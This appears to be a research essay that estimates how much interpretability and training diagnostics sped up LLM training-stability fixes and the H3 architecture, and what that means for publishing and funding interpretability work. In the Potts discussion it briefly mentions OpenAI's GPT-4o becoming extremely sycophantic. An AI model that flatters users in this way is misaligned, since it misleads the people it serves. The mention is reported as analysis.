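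### The cost of a blind sweep

With this test, a blind search for a stability fix would have been cheap. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the token count in Wortsman and colleagues' runs:

- One run of a 10-million-parameter model takes 6 × 10⁷ × 1.31 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.
- Testing 30 changes at seven learning rates takes 210 runs, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations.
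- One run of a 4.8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

The whole sweep therefore used less than half the compute of one full run at 4.8 billion parameters, the size at which the team tested its prediction. Testing the same 30 changes once each at that size would take about 70 times as much compute as the sweep. By the same formula, training Marin's 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as 7,000 sweeps.

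These figures could be off by a factor of a few. The study's parameter counts leave out the output matrix, which matters in a small model. If each token's vector had 384 entries, that matrix would have about 12 million parameters, and including it would roughly double the sweep's estimated compute. Repeating every run with a second seed would double it again. A team could reduce compute by using shorter runs, since halving the number of training steps hardly changed learning-rate sensitivity.

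The calculation also assumes that one of the 30 changes fixes the failure on its own. QK normalization, which has been in the literature since 2020, fits that description. The calculation further assumes that the failure appears in a small model, but Marin's drifting output logits might not have appeared in one.

Above all, someone has to know that a small model at a high learning rate is the right test. Once this was known, other teams used it, including Rybakov and colleagues and Stollenwerk and colleagues. Before 2023, an engineer might reasonably have dismissed a divergence at a learning rate of 0.3 as a badly set learning rate. But the engineer wouldn't have needed to prove that the small and large models failed in the same way, because trying the winning change on the large model would have shown whether it worked.

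If this is right, diagnostics saved very little compute on the search itself. Going without the fix wastes much more. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ operations a year for training, and the low learning rates it needs for stability waste 2% of them. A six-month delay in finding the fix would then waste 10²³ operations, about 600 times as many as the sweep uses.

### Warnings during a run

Internal measurements could also save compute by warning that a run is about to fail. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the longest warnings in *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, the first version of their work on corrupted attention arithmetic. They start from what a component is supposed to compute and ask where a malfunction would first be detectable.

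For low-precision attention, that trace is in the changes to the weights. Biased rounding errors add up along a few directions in proportion to the number of samples n, while random errors grow only as √n. After 10,000 samples, the biased part has grown 10,000-fold and the random part about 100-fold. The monitor subtracts an earlier copy of a weight matrix from the current one and calculates the effective number of directions in the difference. This is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, and the singular values σᵢ are the strengths of the change in each direction. Four equally strong directions give 4, while four directions with strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2.

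In the run with corrupted arithmetic, the loss diverged at about step 22,000. The number of directions in the weight changes had collapsed by about step 13,000, some 9,000 steps earlier. A related measure, based on changes in the product of the query and key matrices, collapsed at about step 5,000, some 17,000 steps before the loss diverged. In the revised version of the paper, the warning described earlier had a lead closer to 4,000 steps.

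The monitors also helped locate faults. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router measurements stayed normal while attention was failing. When the team raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size, the router measurements changed and the attention measure stayed normal.

Huang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and they couldn't easily measure one in their experiments because they define a fault as a deviation from a healthy run of the same model. Without a healthy run to compare against, harmless drift, for instance after a change in data, might look like a fault.

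Internal measurements did less well where researchers did count false alarms. Karlov and Kravatskiy's measure of jaggedness in the loss curve caught all 23 loss spikes. Of the attention-based rules they tested, one that used the lowest attention entropy caught 15, and one that used the largest attention logit caught 4. The attention rules raised fewer false alarms, about 1.6 to 1.7 per 10,000 steps compared with 2.4 for the loss rule, but this difference was far too small to make up for the missed spikes. These spikes may have little to do with attention logits, so the result is better evidence about the importance of choosing the right measurement than about internal measurements in general.

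In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) ran a stricter test while fine-tuning a 600-million-parameter language model, using three harmful training setups with three seeds each and alarm thresholds set on separate seeds. A monitor that tracked how widely the model's internal vectors spread across directions detected the damage in all nine runs, but it did so earlier than the loss on held-out text in only one, by 10 steps. It also raised a false alarm on all three healthy runs. The monitor did help identify the type of damage, because repeating a few training examples made the vectors spread out, while an excessive learning rate mostly had the opposite effect.

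Stopping runs on false alarms can easily waste more compute than catching failures saves. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. A rule that reacted to loss spikes caught 17% of the failures and saved an average of 4% of a run's budget per failed run, or 4 full budgets in total. If every alarm had ended a run, the healthy runs would have lost 12% of their budgets, or 24 full budgets in total. An internal monitor would have to do much better before a team let it stop runs automatically. A false alarm wastes far less if it only prompts an engineer to check the run.

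An early warning also saves little on ordinary spikes. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open language model, describes a monitor that, like the one in *K2-Horizon*, uses only the loss and automatically returns the run to a checkpoint. The run then loses the steps since that checkpoint and the time needed to restart. An early warning saves more when damage builds up before the loss rises, as in the experiment with biased rounding. The latest checkpoint before the rise would already contain damaged weights, and the team might have had to go back to about step 5,000. A reliable alarm at that point would have saved up to 17,000 steps, about three quarters of the work done by the time the loss diverged.

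### Estimated delays

The table gives low and high estimates of how much each fix would have been delayed if engineers could have seen only outcomes. The delay is in recognizing the change as a stability fix, except for QK-Clip, where it is the time to find any solution that keeps both the Muon optimizer and latent attention. The estimates are based on the histories in earlier sections, not on measurements.

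| Fix | Low | High | Reason for the low estimate | Reason for the high estimate | What would change the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | A few months | 2 years | Large runs failed quickly, and small tests are cheap | Lower learning rates kept runs going, and the 2020 paper didn't mention stability | Notes showing how Gilmer and colleagues first tried it |
| Router z-loss | None | None | Google selected it by comparing outcomes | Same | Evidence that someone measured router logits in failing runs first |
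| Output z-loss | None | 1 year | The penalty was already in Google's code | Someone may have tried it for stability after seeing logits drift | Training logs from PaLM or earlier models |
| Soft-capping | None | 2 years | The Gemma 2 team may simply have tried it | It may have been a response to the exploding logits found in 2023 | An account from the Gemma 2 team |
| QK-Clip or an equivalent | A few months | 1 year | Algebra makes QK normalization compatible with latent attention | Teams could switch optimizer or attention design instead | Evidence of an equivalent developed without knowledge of Kimi K2 |
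| Gated attention | None | A few months | The Qwen team noticed fewer loss spikes | The 2023 work on outliers may have suggested the gate | Notes showing whether the Qwen team read that work first |

The range for QK normalization matters most, because so many later models use it and the evidence that diagnostics led to its recognition is strong. The range depends mainly on how many teams were in a position to try the method on a failing model. If each team independently had a 10% chance per year of trying it, the median wait would be a little over two years with three teams, about six and a half months with a dozen, and about three months with 26. A dozen seems a reasonable guess for 2023, though the 10% is hardly more than a guess itself. An engineer who already believed, from the theoretical argument about the softmax, that large logits were harmful would have been much more likely to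 try the method.

Wortsman and colleagues' study showed that almost any laboratory had enough compute to run the test, which favors the low estimate. But the study came after the diagnosis, and one of the people behind the diagnosis proposed it, so the high one is still possible. A record of someone finding QK normalization before 2023 by sweeping learning rates on a small model would bring the estimate close to zero, while records of several teams searching for a fix that way and failing would raise it above two years.

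Adding up the rows would overstate the total delay, because several of the fixes can replace one another. If QK normalization had arrived two years late, teams could have used soft-capping, or the z-loss on attention logits that Zoph and colleagues mentioned in a footnote in 2022. Some of the delays would also have overlapped because they had the same cause. If nobody had noticed exploding attention logits in 2023, both QK normalization and soft-capping might have come later.

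With ordinary telemetry, every delay in the table falls to nearly zero, provided that someone looks at the statistics when a run fails.

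## What the answer implies for interpretability's contribution to capabilities

Reading a number from inside a network is not always interpretability research, so interpretability's contribution to these fixes depends on how the field is defined. The contribution is close to zero under a narrow definition and real under a broad one. Even then, it probably amounts to days or weeks of progress, because finding a stability fix a year earlier speeds up AI by less than a year.

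### From months saved to progress gained

Query-key (QK) normalization is the strongest example in favor of diagnostics, because engineers who saw only outcomes would probably have taken a few months to two years longer to recognize it as a stability fix. In the meantime they would still have trained models, but with lower learning rates and more restarts, which would have used more compute.

Suppose that the fix improves a model as much as 10% more compute would, and that the effective compute behind leading models (more hardware and better methods combined) quadruples every year. Growth then takes log 1.1 / log 4 ≈ 0.07 years, or 25 days, to make up for the missing 10%. A laboratory without the fix therefore stays 25 days behind where it would otherwise be, whether it lacks the fix for three months or two years, and catches up after adopting it.

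| Value of the fix, as extra compute | Lag while the fix is missing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days |
| 10% | 25 days |
| 30% | 69 days |

It's hard to say which row is closest. Failures can waste little directly, as in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, where discarded restarts and recovery used less than 0.5% of the tokens. Higher learning rates can add more, but perhaps less than expected. In the Qwen team's longer runs, gated attention achieved more than 90% of its perplexity improvement without a higher learning rate.

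These figures would be far too low if a missing fix stopped teams from training larger models at all, because the lag would then grow every year. This seems unlikely for QK normalization, because lower learning rates had kept earlier image models stable, and soft-capping or a z-loss on the attention logits could have replaced it.

### Telemetry, mechanisms and who was looking

Research on mechanisms accounts for little of this saving. For both QK normalization and QK-Clip, the teams needed to know how large the attention logits were, but not why they grew.

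Training teams would also have taken most of these measurements if interpretability had never become a research field. The people who looked at the logits at Google and Moonshot, and at the output matrix at Marin, did so because they were training large models and worried about their runs.

Interpretability contributed more clearly to gated attention, since Bondarenko and colleagues designed their gate after studying what individual heads in BERT do. That was research on mechanisms, but its aim was to make models work in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Qwen team later recognized the gate's effect on stability from training outcomes alone.

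The answer therefore depends on what counts as interpretability.

| Definition | What it includes | Contribution to the stability fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Research that explains what parts of a network do, such as studies of individual heads | Close to zero, apart from an early design for gated attention |
| Broad | Any analysis of a network's internals, including a plot of attention logits | Most of the time saved on QK normalization and QK-Clip |

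People who accept the same history can thus disagree about how much interpretability has contributed to capabilities. Under the broad definition, most of the credit goes to engineers who would not call themselves interpretability researchers and who would keep plotting logits even if a funder cut its interpretability grants.

### Three views of the record

Writers on AI safety worry that interpretability, which many of them pursue to make AI safer, also helps companies build more powerful systems, and they have argued about this for years. The forum post *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* argues that research on how particular networks work has led to very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway, and that most advances came from a mix of high-level insight and trial and error. The history of the stability fixes mostly supports this view. Google chose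 the router z-loss by comparing runs, and the Qwen team chose its gate the same way.

Interpretability may instead have a large influence that is too diffuse to trace. An engineer who has read about how attention heads copy information or where they put unused attention may make better guesses for years without citing anyone. The stability fixes offer some evidence of this. The idea that attention needs a way to do nothing began in studies of BERT, and it now appears in StepFun's reasoning about short attention windows and in explanations of the gate in the NanoGPT speedrun. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 citation study, which found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for concepts rather than for changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

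That finding is consistent with either a large diffuse influence or a negligible one. An influence on how people think is hard to rule out, and the lack of a paper trail doesn't settle the question. For the fixes examined here, though, the diffuse influence can't have saved much time. By 2025, a gate could be found by blind or nearly blind search, and Henry and colleagues arrived at QK normalization by reasoning from the softmax formula.

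The linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts makes the strongest claim for interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writing that "all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave". The paper's examples include work on outlier values and attention sinks, the phenomena behind gated attention. Potts concedes that much of this analysis was ad hoc and mixed with intuition and experiment, but counts it as interpretability.

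It seems that people who improve networks usually have some idea of what is going wrong, and that measurements are one source of such ideas. The stronger claim, that every major innovation comes from analyzing how networks learn, is false if analysis means looking inside them, because Google's evolutionary search found useful changes to the transformer by random mutation. If comparing loss curves also counts as analysis, the claim holds for almost any innovation, but it is no longer about looking inside networks.

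Potts also seems to apply a stricter standard for what counts as interpretability when discussing safety. The same essay describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts notes that people found the causes through free-form analysis, but treats interpretability as having played no meaningful role, since nobody is known to have found a responsible circuit or activation. If ad hoc analysis counts as interpretability when it improves performance, it should arguably count here too. Potts could reply that the sycophancy analysis never looked inside the model. But anyone comparing the field's benefits for safety and capabilities should use the same definition of interpretability for both.

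### H3: a design inspired by induction heads

The language model architecture H3 caused the most alarm among people worried about spillover. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) introduced it to improve state space models, which read a text in order and summarize it in a state of fixed size. At each token, the state is a linear function of the previous state and the new input. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model's computation grows only slightly faster than the length, but these models were worse than attention at modeling language.

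To find out why, the team used two artificial tasks motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Olsson and colleagues had argued in 2022 that this copying explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input. In the first task, a model must repeat the token that followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2".

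Existing state space models did poorly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. They designed a layer to supply them:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Here Q, K and V are three projections of the input, like queries, keys and values. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each SSM is a small state space model. In the example, SSM_shift holds the previous token, so when the layer processes "2", it still has the "a" from one step earlier. The inner multiplication passes the "2" to SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs the stored "2".

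| Layer | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Not applicable |

The new layer removed most of the gap to the transformer, which is good evidence that the tasks measured something important. But with two attention layers added (last column), H3 beat the transformer by 1.0 and Gated State Spaces beat it by 0.8. The redesigned layer adds only 0.2 once a model has a little attention, because attention can already do what the older layer could not. The team scaled the hybrid version up to 2.7 billion parameters.

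H3 also drew on work outside interpretability. Fu and colleagues took the three projections and the multiplications from linear attention, an earlier method that replaces the softmax with something that takes less computation. Associative recall was already an established test of memory in neural networks. They also needed a new algorithm, unrelated to interpretability, to make the layer fast on modern processors. Induction heads mainly gave them a reason to believe that two tests requiring little compute would predict performance on real text.

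Interpretability may do more for capabilities by supplying blind search with tests that take little compute than by suggesting particular designs. In training stability, diagnosing exploding logits in large models helped lead to the test of raising the learning rate in small ones, which other teams could then use while looking only at the loss. Similarly, anyone can score a new layer on associative recall without examining its internals. A good test also stays useful after its first success, which makes its contribution harder to count.

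People disagree about whether H3 mattered. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents it as the first real example of interpretability research advancing capabilities, a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It also predicts that H3 and Hyena, a successor that credits the same research, will not speed up AI progress much, and that this type of architecture is unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability, and that none of those advances had made it into the best models.

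The prediction about architecture now looks too pessimistic for hybrids such as Qwen3-Next, which uses a recurrent design in most of its layers. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the selective updates in Mamba, a later state space model. The link is plausible, because Tri Dao co-wrote both the H3 and the Mamba papers. A shared author and a citation are evidence of influence, but they don't show that Mamba depended on the interpretability work. Researchers already had a strong incentive to find a substitute for attention that needs less compute, and a model that can't look up an earlier token in its input fails in ways that are easy to notice without examining its internals. H3 is probably a better example of interpretability contributing to capabilities than any of the stability fixes, but the size of that contribution is just as uncertain.

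### Which fixes were "actionable"?

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to judge their work by what people do with it. They call a piece of work actionable if its insights guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they define actions as decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise". They also rate how precisely the work specifies the action and how well someone has tested it.

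The definition contains a counterfactual but no time limit. If "otherwise" means "ever", almost nothing qualifies. It makes more sense to ask whether the same people would otherwise have made the same decision at about the same time.

| Fix | Insight from inside the network | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Attention logits had grown enormous | Yes for Google's decision to use it in 2023, if reading logits counts as interpretability |
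| Z-loss | None known for the router version; a growing output matrix at Marin | No for the router version; yes for Marin, though only by days or weeks |
| Soft-capping | None on the public record | Unknown |
| Gated attention | Heads put unused attention on separators | Yes for quantization in 2023; no for the Qwen team's discovery that it stabilizes training |

QK-Clip would also qualify if reading logits counts. Orgad and colleagues include any work that aims to explain or analyze a model, so they would probably accept a plot of logits made to explain a divergence. A stricter reader would count only the gate for quantization and perhaps *Swin Transformer V2*, whose team looked at the attention maps of individual heads before changing the formula.

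The definition is useful because applying it requires stating the alternative to interpretability. Orgad and colleagues recommend comparing interpretability methods with simpler ones, such as prompting and fine-tuning, instead of only with each other. For a stability fix, the simpler method is an ablation sweep. Their Mamba example would need a similar comparison. Mamba's designers knew about induction heads, but they might have made the same choice after seeing a model fail at recall, so that knowledge alone isn't enough to credit interpretability.

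### What a controlled test looks like

All of these judgments rest on historical cases, which nobody can rerun. An experiment could compare how well people or AI agents solve the same problem with and without access to a model's internals. Researchers have recently done this for a different problem, explaining the behavior of language models that have already been trained.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behavior and finds its cause by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were evidently the cause.

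The team then turned such experiments into a test:

1. An AI agent reads the conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behavior. True claims come from edits that changed its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15.
2. The agent estimates the probability that the claim is true.
3. Some agents see only the text. Others can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations and describes them in words.

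None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result held for two main target models and for agents from three companies, and it didn't change when another AI model spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. The agents did use the tools. For randomNum, one tool reported that the model was probably thinking of a number between min and max, which helped. But misleading or incomplete outputs canceled out such gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, which the agent could already see in the text, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A check of one tool found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

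The team also looked at four published cases in which researchers had used one of these tools to explain a behavior. In each case, Anthropic's Opus model could guess the explanation from a description of the behavior alone. Stability fixes raise a similar question, because a tool may have led someone to an idea that was also available without it. Still, guessing after the fact is easier than it looks, because someone has already decided which behavior deserves an explanation and how to describe it.

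The result provides little direct evidence about training stability, where the task differs in ways that favor inspection. Reading a conversation reveals most of what matters about a simple mistake, but a loss curve shows almost nothing about which part of a network is failing. The largest attention logit is also an exact number, whereas a description in words may be wrong. Inspection also has more room to help when experiments are expensive. In CHIVE's setting, anyone can check a hypothesis by editing the prompt, and a whole investigation costs $1–2, while testing a hypothesis about a large training run can take thousands of processors.

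The design would transfer well to training stability, however. Researchers could prepare a set of training runs that fail for different reasons, let some agents see only the loss and others also see internal statistics, and measure how much compute each group uses before it gets a stable model. A third group, which also has tools for examining individual attention heads, would show how much mechanistic analysis adds to the statistics. The failures would have to be new, or the agents would remember known fixes such as QK normalization. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the case studies in AI companies' safety reports lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript. Papers on training stability likewise rarely report what an engineer with only the loss curve would have tried.

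### Decisions to publish and fund

The record gives researchers little reason to keep ordinary interpretability findings secret for fear of helping companies stabilize their training runs. Those companies have already plotted their own attention logits, and a paper explaining what an attention head does would have added little that they needed.

Interpretability's contribution to capabilities could still grow, even if it has been small so far. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* argues that interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it is not yet good enough to do much for anything. If so, better tools would help both safety and capabilities. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* describes how companies could use such tools to notice where their models are inefficient. The stability work offers small examples of this. Wortsman and colleagues, for instance,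 tracked the size of gradients and found that the optimizer constant ε was too large. Diagnostics should also become more useful as training runs grow, because each blind trial at full scale costs more while reading a statistic stays cheap.

A record of harmless publications is also weaker evidence than it seems if a few publications have most of the impact, as the post on publishing predicts. If one paper in a hundred gives a large boost to capabilities, there is still about a 60% chance that fifty papers in a row will be harmless, so such a run doesn't show that the next paper is safe.

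The post recommends first showing work with high potential for capabilities to a few trusted people, and publishing the rest widely. The researchers it quotes disagree about how openly to share work. Nate Soares would prefer a large community that shares its findings internally and keeps them from the outside world. Neel Nanda thinks that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it, and that trying to track indirect effects mostly leads to paralysis. Stephen Casper argues that if a project is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, and notes that many methods that make networks easier to interpret also worsen their performance.

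Nanda's position fits the evidence on stability fixes best, at least for work on what trained models do. The indirect effects are hard to trace, even with years of hindsight and published training logs. The exception is work that mainly produces a test that takes little compute and predicts performance or stability at large scale. H3 and the learning-rate sweeps both suggest that such tests spread quickly and help people who never look inside a network. Researchers who develop these tests have more reason to consider who will use them.

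Low spillover into capabilities does not by itself justify a grant from a funder who cares about safety, because the safety benefits may be low too. One commenter on the H3 case study argued that interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities. The ratio of safety benefit to spillover matters, as does what the same researchers would otherwise be doing. The stability fixes give a funder who wants faster AI progress even less reason to pay for studies of individual heads. Logging the largest attention logit and the norms of each layer would have captured nearly all of the benefit, and most large training teams can afford to do that themselves.
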